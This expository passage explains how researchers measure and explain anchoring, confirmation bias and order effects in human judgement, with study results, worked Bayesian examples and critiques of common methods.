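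The evidence is mixed on whether paying people for accuracy reduces anchoring. Payment made no difference in the 1974 experiments, but *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found weaker anchoring in studies that offered incentives. In the price studies, the average correlation fell from 0.31 with no payment to 0.16 when every participant's answer had real consequences, but the difference was no longer clear once Li and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies. The metastudy found at most a small effect of incentives, which suggests that much of the apparent benefit of payment comes from other differences between the studies. Lieder and Griffiths found that incentives reduced anchoring in their experiments, so payment may still help in some tasks.

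### Rival explanations and how to separate them

Psychologists have proposed three main explanations of anchoring. People may adjust too little from the anchor, recall facts that fit it, or use the response scale differently after seeing it. All three predict that a high anchor will produce higher estimates than a low one, so the basic experiment can't separate them.

According to the adjustment theory, people start at the anchor and move away from it in steps until they reach a value that seems plausible. Because plausible values form a range, they stop at the end nearest the anchor. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich originally developed this version for starting points that people supply themselves. Someone estimating the freezing point of vodka, for example, may start from 0°C and move down. If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor.

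Röseler and colleagues tested this prediction in four experiments with 898 people in total, and registered their plans in advance. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after being told, for example, that the true length was above a certain number. These numbers, the anchors, were half or twice the true length. One group had about two minutes for the whole task, and the other had no time limit. Estimates were 1,629 km longer after high anchors than after low ones in the hurried group, and 1,507 km longer in the other group. The 122 km gap between the groups could easily be due to chance.

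Another experiment used questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman's study, such as what the top speed of a house cat is. Participants under time pressure answered in about four seconds on average, compared with ten seconds for the rest. Both groups showed strong anchoring, and the time limit again made no clear difference.

The remaining two experiments changed how people answered so that they could respond faster. In one, 290 people had between 4 and 22 seconds per pair of European cities to click on a line showing how far apart they were. The anchors often had the opposite of their usual effect. For cities 411 km apart, average estimates ranged from 609 to 650 km after low anchors and from 415 to 453 km after high ones. For cities 864 km apart, the anchors made little consistent difference. In the other experiment, 60 people saw a grid of letters for two seconds and chose between the true number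 of *b*s and a wrong number closer to the anchor. The anchors had no clear effect on their choices.

Time pressure did not clearly increase anchoring in any of the four experiments. When Röseler and colleagues combined them, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086. The two experiments with new response formats are weaker tests, because time pressure can't strengthen anchoring if the task produces none. They do show that asking people to click on a line instead of typing a number may not produce the usual effect.

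The results count against the idea that people move steadily away from the anchor the longer they think, but they don't rule out every theory of adjustment. Hurried people might adjust faster, or finish adjusting in less time than any of these experiments allowed. Röseler and colleagues suggest that people may overshoot and then come back towards the anchor. They still consider adjustment theories the most promising, partly because such theories can make exact predictions.

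The findings of Röseler and colleagues also conflict with those of Lieder and Griffiths, who found that people relied more on anchors when they were penalised for taking longer. Röseler and colleagues object that the task in that study was so unlike a normal anchoring experiment that it may have measured something else. Their own method of having people answer by clicking on a line was also unusual, but in the river and cat experiments people typed their answers, and there anchoring was strong and time still had no clear effect.

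People might also stay near the anchor because they are reluctant to make large adjustments, even when they have plenty of time. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes that this reluctance explains part of the effect. On this account, anchoring need not weaken as people think for longer.

The second explanation, selective accessibility, is that anchoring results from what people recall. Someone who has to judge whether a city's average temperature is above a high number may think of hot days there, and those days will still be on their mind when they make an estimate. Bahník and Strack, in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, tested this with questions about New York. After comparing the city's average annual temperature with 102°F, people gave higher estimates of its winter temperature, but not its summer temperature, than a group that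 made no comparison. After a comparison with −4°F, they gave lower estimates for summer but not for winter.

Selective accessibility can explain this pattern. A high anchor brings summer to mind, which people estimating the summer temperature would think of anyway. For people estimating the winter temperature, the anchor adds memories of hot weather that raise their estimates. The other main theories have difficulty explaining why the anchor would affect estimates for only one season.

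Later tests went against the theory. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, repeated an experiment whose result supporters had treated as a distinctive sign of selective recall. Four attempts did not produce that result, and a fifth experiment with a different method also failed to support the theory. Bahník tested the theory more directly in *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, asking people to name an example of the category they had just compared with an anchor. The anchors did not lead people to name matching examples. The New York result still needs an explanation, but it is not enough to show that selective recall is the usual cause of anchoring.

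In the third explanation, scale distortion, the anchor affects how large other numbers seem. Someone might normally estimate that a giraffe weighs 1,000 pounds. After they consider a much smaller weight, 1,000 pounds seems heavier, so they choose a lower number even though their idea of a giraffe has not changed.

This theory predicts that an anchor will affect later answers in the same unit even if it concerned something else. Daniel Mochon and Shane Frederick found that comparing a number with the price of a GPS device influenced estimates of a camera's price about as much as comparing it with the price of the camera itself. *Variations on anchoring* explains that estimating a wolf's weight also affects a later estimate of a giraffe's weight if both are in the same unit. Selective accessibility does not easily explain this, because facts about wolves reveal little about giraffes.

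If scale distortion causes anchoring, however, considering other numbers in the same unit should replace the first anchor's effect. *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) tested this with 512 people and 13 objects, including the Eiffel Tower and the world's longest ship. For each object, participants watched an on-screen slot machine produce a random number from 1 to 1,000 and judged whether the object's size in metres was larger or smaller. After all 13 comparisons, they estimated the sizes in the same order, so twelve other questions in metres came between each object's comparison and its estimate.

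The original anchors still affected estimates, which were about 234 metres higher for the highest anchor than for the lowest, equivalent to an anchoring index of about 0.23. The anchor for the previous object in the list had no clear effect. This is strong evidence that anchoring in the standard procedure does not depend on a brief distortion of the scale, though Bahník acknowledges that participants might have recalled the anchors when making their estimates. Scale distortion also remains the best explanation of how an estimate of one object can affect an estimate of another, although that effect was much smaller in this experiment.

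The metastudy's results best fit adjustment theories and theories that attribute anchoring to noise in people's judgements. They fit selective accessibility less well. People showed more anchoring when they had a second mental task, as one would expect if adjustment takes effort. But Röseler and colleagues cite an earlier replication in which mental load made no difference, and time pressure did not increase anchoring in their own experiments. A second task may make each adjustment harder, while a time limit may only make people work faster. An experiment that varied both and recorded each step of people's adjustments could test this.

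## How to measure confirmation bias

The term "confirmation bias" covers three things people do with evidence: choosing what to look for, deciding how much weight to give what they find, and later remembering some of it. Someone can search one-sidedly and still weigh the results fairly, so each activity needs its own test, whereas anchoring can be measured with two questions about a number. Researchers first used the term in 1977, according to Simply Psychology's *Confirmation Bias*, 17 years after the best-known test of how people search for evidence appeared.

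### Searching for evidence: the 2-4-6 task

In a 1960 experiment, Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers and their reason for choosing each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. If they announced a wrong rule, he told them so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

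One 19-year-old student took 17 minutes to find it:

| Numbers tried or rule announced | Her reason | Wason's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | two added each time | fits |
| 14, 16, 18 | even numbers in order | fits |
| 20, 22, 24 | same reason | fits |
| 1, 3, 5 | two added each time | fits |
| **Rule: add two each time** | | wrong |
| 2, 6, 10 | middle number is the average of the others | fits |
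| 1, 50, 99 | same reason | fits |
| **Rule: the middle number is the average** | | wrong |
| 3, 10, 17 | seven added each time | fits |
| 0, 3, 6 | three added each time | fits |
| **Rule: neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount** | | wrong |
| 12, 8, 4 | same number subtracted each time | does not fit |
| **Rule: add the same number each time** | | wrong |
| 1, 4, 9 | any three numbers in order | fits |
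| **Rule: any three numbers in order of size** | | right |

Every set she tried before her first announcement fitted the rule she had in mind, "add two each time". That rule was too narrow. She could have found this out by trying 2, 6, 10, which breaks her rule but fits Wason's, but she tried it only after he had told her she was wrong. A set that broke both rules, such as 6, 4, 2, would not have helped, because Wason would have rejected it whether or not her rule was right.

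Only six of the 29 students named the rule without first announcing a wrong one. These six tried eight sets on average before announcing it, while the 22 who began with a wrong rule tried fewer than four. The remaining student never announced a rule. Wason also counted how often each student's sets conflicted with the reasons the student had given so far, and divided this by how often the sets agreed with those reasons. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22.

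Of the 13 students who announced exactly one wrong rule, ten got it right on their next announcement. Others found a rule hard to give up. After hearing that a rule was wrong, students next tried a set that still fitted it in more than half of cases, and three students announced the same rule again in different words. Wason pointed out that in real life there is nobody to tell people that their conclusion is wrong.

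### When a positive test is the better one

The students relied mostly on positive tests, meaning they checked cases where their hypothesis predicted a "yes". Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that this is not the same as avoiding evidence against the hypothesis, since a positive test can come back with a "no". That can't happen in Wason's task, which he deliberately designed so that every set of numbers that fits the hypothesis "goes up by two" also fits the actual rule, "increasing numbers".

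With a different rule, the same tests would have worked. If the rule had been "three even numbers", a student who guessed "add two each time" would have found the mistake by trying 1, 3, 5. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", only positive tests could have exposed it, because any set that doesn't go up by two also breaks that rule.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, and a doctor has a checklist meant to pick out exactly those 100. The doctor can check it by examining someone it picks out (a positive test) or someone it leaves out (a negative test). The checklist is wrong if someone it picks out is healthy or someone it leaves out is ill.

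| Checklist | Chance that a positive test exposes an error | Chance that a negative test exposes an error |
|---|---|---|
| Picks out 100 people, 50 of them ill | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% | 50 ÷ 900 ≈ 6% |
| Too narrow: picks out 50 people, all of them ill | 0 ÷ 50 = 0% | 50 ÷ 950 ≈ 5% |
| Too broad: picks out 200 people, including all 100 who are ill | 100 ÷ 200 = 50% | 0 ÷ 800 = 0% |

In the top row, the checklist wrongly includes 50 people and wrongly leaves out 50. The people wrongly included are much easier to find because they are among 100 people, while those wrongly left out are among 900. The same holds whenever a hypothesis picks out about the right number of cases and those cases are a minority. Klayman and Ha argue that most things people try to explain are uncommon, such as schizophrenia, which affects less than 1% of people. Positive tests fail completely only when the truth includes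 everything in the guess and more, as in the 2-4-6 task.

The best test also depends on which mistake does more harm. An employer who mainly fears hiring incompetent people should check the applicants they judged competent. A health service that fears missing cases of an infectious disease should re-examine people who tested negative, even though it will find few errors per person examined.

A preference for positive tests is therefore weak evidence of bias on its own. An investigator also has to show that, given what the person knew at the time, another test would have been more likely to expose an error. Wason's students could not know beforehand that their guesses were too narrow, although they had unlimited chances to find out.

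Small changes to the task also make a large difference. Klayman and Ha describe a version in which the experimenters labelled sets in increasing order "DAX" and all others "MED", instead of saying whether each set fitted a rule. People made even fewer negative tests than usual but were much more successful, because they looked for a rule for each group and ran positive tests of both. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), students who only had to assess a hypothesis, not invent it, consistently tried to disconfirm it.

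### Four cards and an interview

In Wason's other well-known test, the selection task, people choose which evidence they need to check a rule. In one version, they see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on the front has an even number on the back. They have to say which cards they would turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Turning over the 4 is useless, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too. Most people choose E and 4, or only E. More than 90% of Wason's participants got it wrong, according to Big Think.

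Choosing the 4 is useless, and so a mistake by any standard of search, if people understand the rule as the experimenter does. But Klayman and Ha note that in ordinary speech "if" often means something closer to "if and only if". On that reading, even numbers should appear only behind vowels, so the 4 is worth turning over. They see the usual answer, the E and the 4, as another case of positive testing. People check a card that should have the property (the E) and a card that does have it (the 4), which is often a good way to test a two-way rule.

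People do much better when the subject makes it obvious that the rule works only one way. If the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, participants are far more likely to check the beer drinkers and the people under 19, and to ignore a 30-year-old with a cola. Poor performance with letters and numbers therefore doesn't reliably predict how someone will check a rule they understand well.

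In a third test of search, people choose interview questions. In studies by Mark Snyder and William Swann, some participants had to find out whether a person was an extrovert and others whether the person was an introvert. Both groups tended to pick questions that suit someone already known to have the trait, such as asking a supposed extrovert what they would do to liven up a party. Such a question is a poor test because introverts and extroverts answer it in much the same way. The likelihood ratio in Bayes's rule is therefore close to 1, and the answer should hardly change anyone's mind.

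The error is choosing an uninformative question, not choosing a positive test, which is a question where a "yes" would support the hypothesis. When later researchers offered better questions, people chose reasonably informative ones but still preferred positive tests. For instance, they tested whether someone was an introvert by asking whether the person was shy.

### Weighing evidence: the death-penalty study

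Researchers test how people weigh evidence by giving the same evidence to people who start with different beliefs and comparing their reactions. In the best-known example, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper studied opinions on the death penalty. From 151 Stanford students, they chose 24 supporters and 24 opponents with strong, consistent views.

Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it did not. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, while the other compared neighbouring states with different laws, and the experimenters varied which method produced which finding. The students saw each study's result first, then its method, some criticisms and a reply. On scales from −8 to 8, they rated how well done and how convincing each study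 was, and reported how far it had changed their views.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated this procedure online with 118 people. They set out both sets of results in an online appendix:

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, repeat | Opponents, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality rating of the study that found deterrence, minus that of the other study | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.2 | −2.8 |
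| The same difference for how convincing the studies were | 3.2 | −2.2 | 4.1 | −2.2 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |

Both groups thought the study that agreed with them was better, which Lord and his co-authors called biased assimilation. Both also said that reading the mixed evidence had strengthened their original view. This second effect, attitude polarisation, would be much more worrying, because it would mean that more evidence drives people further apart.

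The replication leaves little doubt that people give these answers. It is less clear that their views moved apart, because the 1979 design had two weaknesses. One is that students reported their own change of mind. Someone who has just written a defence of a view may feel surer of it but still answer a question about the death penalty the same way as before. Four studies by Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarisation when people reported how their attitudes had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that instead compared people's answers before and after reading has found it.

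Some individuals may still polarise. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that a few people moved from a moderate view to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence. They distinguished this from people moving from a neutral view to a moderate one, which can look similar.

The other weakness is that every student in the 1979 study read the same mixture of evidence. Without a comparison group that read something else, nobody can tell how the evidence affected their views.

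### Do people become more extreme?

Guess and Coppock added the missing comparison by randomly assigning supporters and opponents of the death penalty to read two studies that found deterrence, two that found the opposite, one of each, or combinations that included an inconclusive study. The experiment had 686 participants, according to *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*.

Replacing two studies against deterrence with two in favour raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. If hostile evidence had backfired, opponents who read the two studies in favour would have believed in deterrence less than those who read the two against. The effect on support for the death penalty was smaller, about 0.7 points among supporters, and neither kind of evidence had a clear effect on support among opponents.

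Two other experiments gave similar results. About 1,170 people watched a pair of videos on the minimum wage. Among supporters of a higher wage, those who saw two videos against it proposed a minimum about $1.70 an hour lower than those who saw one video on each side. Among opponents, those who saw two videos in favour proposed a minimum about $0.60 higher, though that difference could be due to chance.

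The other experiment tested whether evidence about gun laws changed opinions in a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans, starting about ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. The evidence had little effect. The effect was clearest among people who already favoured stricter gun laws. Evidence that such laws do not work reduced the share of this group who supported them by about eight percentage points.

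Across the three experiments, Guess and Coppock made 24 estimates of how a group responded to evidence for or against something. In 23 of them, the group moved in the direction of the evidence. A group's average can hide individuals who moved the other way, so backlash may still happen, but it must be uncommon or weak. Wood and Porter reached the same conclusion about factual corrections in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. They tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, and none made people believe the falsehood more strongly.

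There is good evidence that people rate evidence as weaker when it contradicts their views, but little evidence that it usually makes those views more extreme. Investigators therefore need to keep the two claims separate, because a person can call a study badly done and still be somewhat persuaded by it.

### When it is reasonable to discount a surprising study

Even the ratings are not clear proof of bias. Suppose someone has good reason to be 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder. Suppose also that 80% of studies are sound and always give the right answer, and that the rest are so flawed that their results are no better than a coin toss.

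This person reads a study that finds the penalty does not deter. By their estimates, there was an 8% chance that the study would be sound and find this (0.8 × 0.1) and a 10% chance that it would be flawed and find this (0.2 × 0.5). The probability that the study is sound is therefore 8 ÷ 18, or 44%. For a study that finds deterrence, the corresponding chances are 72% and 10%, so the probability is 72 ÷ 82, or 88%. A reader who is 90% sure of the opposite would reverse these ratings. Two readers who follow Bayes's rule would therefore disagree about the studies much as the Stanford students did.

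But the believer should still become much less confident. A report of no deterrence is nine times as likely if the penalty does not deter as if it does, so it should move the believer's odds from 9:1 in favour of deterrence to even. A believer who dismissed the report as probably flawed and stayed at 90% would be making an error. If an equally trustworthy study then found deterrence, the odds would return to 9:1, so in this example mixed evidence should leave both sides where they started.

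Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that, under other assumptions, even polarisation can be rational. Guess and Coppock explain that this can happen when people disagree about how likely the evidence would be if each side were right. For example, supporters of a policy may trust comparisons between states, while opponents trust comparisons over time. If each method favours the side that trusts it, the same two studies, one of each kind, will push the groups apart.

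Political evidence is therefore a poor way of measuring biased weighing precisely, since nobody knows how much each study ought to count. Researchers can avoid this problem by using evidence whose reliability they control. In one task in *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, people see a batch of numbers, say whether the average is above or below 50, see a second batch, and then estimate the average. The researchers model the estimate as

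estimate = *w*₁ × first batch + *w*₂ × second batch + noise

They fit the weights separately for trials in which the second batch agreed with the person's choice and trials in which it did not. Confirmation bias is the difference between the two values of *w*₂. For example, if *w*₂ is 0.5 when the second batch agrees and 0.3 when it disagrees, people give much more weight to numbers that support their choice. The researchers had found such a difference in earlier work. This difference is harder to justify as reasonable distrust, because numbers above 50 are as reliable as numbers below it.

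### Learning from wins and losses

A related line of research looks for confirmation bias in how people learn from rewards. Participants choose repeatedly between two options that pay out at different rates, like a pair of slot machines. Researchers assume that people keep a running value for each option and update it after every result:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

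The learning rate determines how far one result moves the value. To allow for bias, researchers use two rates, one for results that confirm the person's choice and one for results that count against it. When the chosen machine pays more than expected, the result confirms the choice.

Suppose a person values a machine at 0.5, then wins (a reward of 1) and then loses (a reward of 0). With a learning rate of 0.2 for both results, the value rises to 0.6 and then falls to 0.48. With rates of 0.3 for confirming results and 0.1 for disconfirming ones, it rises to 0.65 and falls only to 0.585. A person with these unequal rates values the machine more after one win and one loss than before, and will probably choose it again.

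Some experiments use a stricter test by also showing people what the machine they rejected would have paid. Someone who merely learns more from good news would do so for both machines, but someone with confirmation bias would learn more about the rejected machine when it does badly.

People might also keep choosing the same machine out of habit, whatever it pays. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran examined whether researchers can tell this habit apart from a difference in learning rates. The usual approach is to fit a model that includes both and see whether the difference remains. Vidal-Perez and colleagues tested this approach on simulated players who had the habit but learned equally from confirming and disconfirming results. They based the players on real participants in ten published experiments. Fitting the model to the simulated choices wrongly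 indicated confirmation bias for nearly all ten experiments.

Part of the false bias came from a common fitting method that assumes the habit is probably weak. A method without that assumption reduced the false bias but did not remove it. In simulations of one of the tasks, the false bias disappeared only after about 7,000 choices per person, whereas the real experiments had between 96 and 720.

Vidal-Perez and his colleagues therefore proposed testing whether the measured bias is larger than the false bias that habit alone would produce, rather than whether it is above zero. They estimated each participant's habit assuming equal learning rates, simulated 1,001 sets of choices for each participant, and measured the bias in those sets. The bias measured in the real choices had to exceed nearly all the simulated averages.

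| Measure of bias | Experiments with a significant bias, usual method | Experiments with a significant bias, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two learning rates | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Difference divided by the sum of the two rates | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Only three of the ten experiments passed the new test on both measures. But when the researchers pooled all ten, the bias was clearly larger than habit could explain on both measures. So people in these tasks probably learn more from results that confirm their choices, but a single experiment of the usual size is weak evidence for this. Claims that one group has more of this bias than another are weaker still, because the groups may differ in habit instead.

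Vidal-Perez and his colleagues propose a task that could avoid the problem. It has four machines, two with a high average payout and two with a low one. In each pair, one machine's payouts vary more than the other's. People first choose between high-average and low-average machines, and see both payouts after each choice. They then choose between machines with the same average, without seeing any more results.

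Someone with confirmation bias gives too much weight to the best payouts of the good machines, which they usually chose, and to the worst payouts of the bad ones, which they usually rejected. They should therefore prefer the more variable of the two good machines and the steadier of the two bad ones. Someone choosing out of habit should have no preference in either pair, and someone who likes risk should choose the more variable machine in both. So far, only simulations support this proposal.

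### Do search, weighing and memory go together?

If confirmation bias were a single tendency, people who search for evidence one-sidedly should also weigh and remember it one-sidedly. Teovanović and Berthet tested this with 200 people in France in *On a generality of confirmation bias*. They adapted the 2-4-6 task, the selection task and the interview task so that each measured search, weighing and memory separately, giving nine measures.

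In the search task, participants said which evidence they would use to test a hypothesis. In the weighing task, they read pieces of evidence and said whether each was informative. In the memory task, they saw a list of results, some from the earlier tasks and some new, and said which they had seen before. The bias score for each task was the difference between a person's responses to confirming and disconfirming items.

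The table gives the standardised effect size (*d*) of each bias, measured against a score of zero:

| Task | Search | Weighing | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection task | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2-4-6 task | 1.04 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Interview task | 0.51 | 0.09 | −0.02 |

The bias was clear in seven of the nine measures, and largest for search. Teovanović and Berthet suggest that search may have shown the most bias partly because all three tasks were originally tests of search. They also cite a 2022 study that used the same four controversial topics throughout. It too found the most bias in search and less in weighing, but none in memory.

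The scoring behind these figures can count a sensible choice as bias. In an item from *Confirmation bias 2-4-6 task*, people imagine that they believe a rule is "a sequence of even numbers" and say whether they would try 2-4-6 and 3-5-7. Anyone who would try only 2-4-6 gets the highest possible bias score, although Klayman and Ha showed that testing an example that fits the rule is often sensible.

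The selection-task score is easier to defend. *Confirmation bias*, a page with items from the same research, gives the rule that any exam paper with a mark above 16 has the comment "Excellent". People get the highest bias score if they turn over the paper showing "Excellent", which cannot disprove the rule, but not the one showing "Good", which can.

A different weakness of the memory scores is that a person who forgets everything and guesses that they have seen whatever fits the hypothesis will appear to have a biased memory. Comparing answers about items the person was shown with answers about new items would show how much of the score comes from guessing.

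Teovanović and Berthet tested whether the biases go together by correlating people's nine scores. The correlations averaged only 0.22. A model with three separate but related tendencies, for search, weighing and memory, fit the scores best. Grouping the scores by task fit no better than assuming a single general tendency, and adding a general tendency to the three did not clearly improve the fit. They concluded that "confirmation bias" is an umbrella term for several related biases.

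*A common factor underlying individual differences in confirmation bias* (Berthet, Teovanović and de Gardelle, 2024) sounds more favourable to the idea of a single bias, although it seems to use the same data. The reason, given in an earlier version, *A common factor underlying confirmation bias in hypothesis testing tasks*, is that scores for the same activity in different tasks were more alike than scores for different activities in the same task. For example, people who weighed evidence one-sidedly in the selection task tended to do so in the 2-4-6 task as well (a correlation of 0.66). This suggests that the tests measure more than the quirks of a particular puzzle, but it doesn't show that one tendency underlies all three activities.

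Even the separate tendency for search has weak support, because correlations between the three search scores ranged only from 0.13 to 0.30. Unreliable measurement may partly explain these low correlations. Each score rested on three or four items, and *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, an earlier review, had found no study that reported a reliable objective measure of confirmation bias. The selection-task scores were fairly consistent from item to item, but the interview scores were much less so. Search and weighing scores from the same task never correlated above 0.38, so an investigator who wants to know whether a particular judge weighs evidence fairly should test weighing directly.

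## How to measure recency and other order effects

To test for an order effect, researchers give two randomly formed groups the same items of evidence in opposite orders and compare their final judgements. If earlier items count for more, the result is a primacy effect, the opposite of recency.

*A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) describes an experiment by Bergus and colleagues in which 315 physicians estimated the chance that a woman had an infection. All of them first read about her complaint. Some then saw her medical history and physical examination findings, followed by her laboratory results. The others saw the laboratory results before the history and examination findings.

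| Order | Complaint only | After the next item | After the last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination, then laboratory results | 67% | 78% | 51% |
| Laboratory results, then history and examination | 67% | 44% | 59% |

The history pointed towards an infection and the laboratory results pointed away from one. A simple measure of the order effect is the final judgement when the evidence for infection came last, minus the final judgement when it came first. Here that is 59 − 51 = 8 percentage points. A positive difference indicates recency and a negative one indicates primacy.

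The intermediate estimates help show which evidence produced the order effect. Converted to odds, they imply that the laboratory results divided the odds of infection by about 3.4 when presented last and about 2.6 when presented first. The history multiplied the odds by about 1.8 in either position. These factors are rough because they come from group averages, but they suggest that the physicians overreacted to late laboratory results or underreacted to early ones.

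### When order should not matter

Under Bayes's rule, the order of the evidence does not affect the final belief, whether the items are independent, like the two medical tests earlier, or overlap. If two witnesses have compared notes, whichever speaks second adds less than a witness who had not. Someone who allows for this correctly will reach the same belief in either order.

The order of evidence should affect a judgement when a later report corrects an earlier one or the world has changed in between. Rottman and Zhang (2025), in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, give the example of an allergy drug that makes many people tired until they develop a tolerance after several days. Anyone deciding whether to take it tomorrow should give more weight to how they felt yesterday than to how they felt last week. An experimenter can rule out such reasons for using order by making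 clear that what people are judging stays fixed and that the evidence is in random order.

Outside the laboratory, investigators cannot rerun events in a different order. Suppose that sales of flood insurance jump after a flood and then fall over several dry years. This may reflect recency, because if the risk is stable, last year's flood predicts next year's risk no better than an equally bad flood ten years ago. But sales could also follow this pattern because the river has become more dangerous, or because some residents moved in too recently to know about the older flood. An investigator would need to compare how strongly recent and older floods affect sales with how well each predicts the next flood.

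### The belief-adjustment model

The best-known theory of order effects is the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. In it, people start from their current belief and adjust it for each new item:

new belief = old belief + weight × (evidence − reference point)

Beliefs run from 0 to 1, and evidence runs from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). When people judge whether each item counts for or against a claim, the reference point is zero. Negative evidence is weighted by the old belief, and positive evidence by one minus the old belief. A stronger belief therefore falls further after negative evidence and rises less after positive evidence, as Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) explain in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

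Take someone who starts at 0.5 and receives one item worth +0.6 and one worth −0.6. If the good news comes first:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, then 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32

If the bad news comes first:

0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

The same two items leave this person's belief at 0.32 or 0.68 depending on their order, a recency effect of 0.36. Under Bayes's rule, an item that raises a belief from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the odds by four. An equal and opposite item divides them by four, so the belief returns to 0.5 in either order.

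When all the evidence points the same way, the model predicts no order effect. With items worth +0.6 and +0.2, a belief that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.8 and then 0.84 if the stronger item comes first, or to 0.6 and then 0.84 if the weaker item comes first. The final belief is the same because the stronger item always closes 60% of the remaining distance to 1 and the weaker item always closes 20%.

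These calculations assume that people update after every item. The model makes different predictions for people who give a single judgement at the end, as Pietsch and Messier (2017), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting*, set out in their review. For mixed evidence, the predictions are:

| Evidence | Judging after each item | Judging once at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short series, simple items | Recency | Primacy |
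| Short series, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Long series | Shift towards primacy | Shift towards primacy |

The idea behind the right-hand column is that people who judge only at the end can take in simple evidence as a whole, starting from what they learned first. If the evidence is too complex for that, they update item by item instead, which produces recency. In a long series, people tire, and each new item is a smaller share of what they have seen, so later items move them less.

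"Complex" covers both how much information each item contains and how unfamiliar the task is, so the same evidence can be simple for one person and complex for another. This makes the model hard to refute if researchers can decide after seeing the results which tasks were complex. In an experiment by Kennedy, auditors and business students made a single judgement, at the end, about whether a company could stay in business. The students showed recency and the auditors did not. Pietsch and Messier count both results in the model's favour, although the model predicts primacy for simple evidence, not the absence of an order effect.

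In other studies of accountants, experience generally failed to reduce recency and sometimes increased it, but the students in Kennedy's experiment showed less recency when they had to justify their judgements. Pietsch and Messier cite an earlier review that concluded from such results that recency in short series depends more on effort than on experience.

### Does recency survive training and practice?

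In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues, 1993), participants still showed recency after training to help them understand the task and assess each item. This suggests that recency doesn't arise only because people misunderstand an unfamiliar task. As the model predicts, the effect was larger when conflicting items were further apart in value. But the difference in value also determined the size of the effect when two items pointed the same way, a case where the model predicts no effect.

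Practice with feedback reduces order effects more than instruction does, because people can learn from their mistakes. In *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating* (Zhang, Johnson and Wang, 1996), 40 students played a naval captain deciding whether an approaching aircraft was friendly or hostile. They learned whether it was on a commercial air route and whether it answered a radio warning by identifying itself as a commercial plane. Either clue alone gave an 80% chance of the right answer. When the clues conflicted, there was a 50% chance that the aircraft was friendly.

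Each student made 50 decisions and found out after each one whether it was right. The students learned most of the probabilities well. Yet when they then rated an aircraft that was off the route but had identified itself as commercial, they thought it friendlier if they read about the radio reply last. Their decisions also showed signs of recency, though the difference was clear for only one of the two combinations of conflicting clues.

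In later work on a similar task, recency appeared early in training and then disappeared as training continued. That would make sense if people rely on the latest clue only until they know how reliable each clue is. But *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) reports three more experiments with hostile and commercial planes, and their results generally agreed with Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions despite the training. Experienced judges may still show recency, so investigators should test for it after training as well as before.

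### When first impressions win

Primacy is well known from research on how people judge one another. People tend to think better of someone if they hear about the good traits before the bad ones. Primacy also appears in research on causal learning, where people work out from a series of cases whether one thing causes another.

In a typical experiment, a medicine seems to help in the first half of the cases and to do harm in the second half, so its average effect is zero. Participants then judge its overall effect. Those who say it helps have given more weight to the first half (primacy), and those who say it harms have given more weight to the second (recency). Rottman and Zhang cite nine studies that found primacy and five that found recency, including two that found both. The effects are usually small, which suggests that people seldom ignore or forget either half.

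One explanation is that people form a hypothesis early and hold on to it while they have the mental capacity. Participants' judgements moved towards recency when experimenters gave them more to keep in mind, and people with better working memory showed slightly more primacy. On this account, primacy takes effort, and people show recency when they cannot make that effort. This is hard to reconcile with the accounting studies, in which more effort reduced recency but did not obviously replace it with primacy.

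The wording of the question also affects whether recency appears. In a study by Matute and colleagues, people roughly averaged all the cases when they judged the strength of a cause, but gave more weight to recent cases when they used the same data to predict what would happen next. Relying on recent cases is sensible if the cause may be changing, so an investigator who wants to measure an error should ask explicitly about the whole series.

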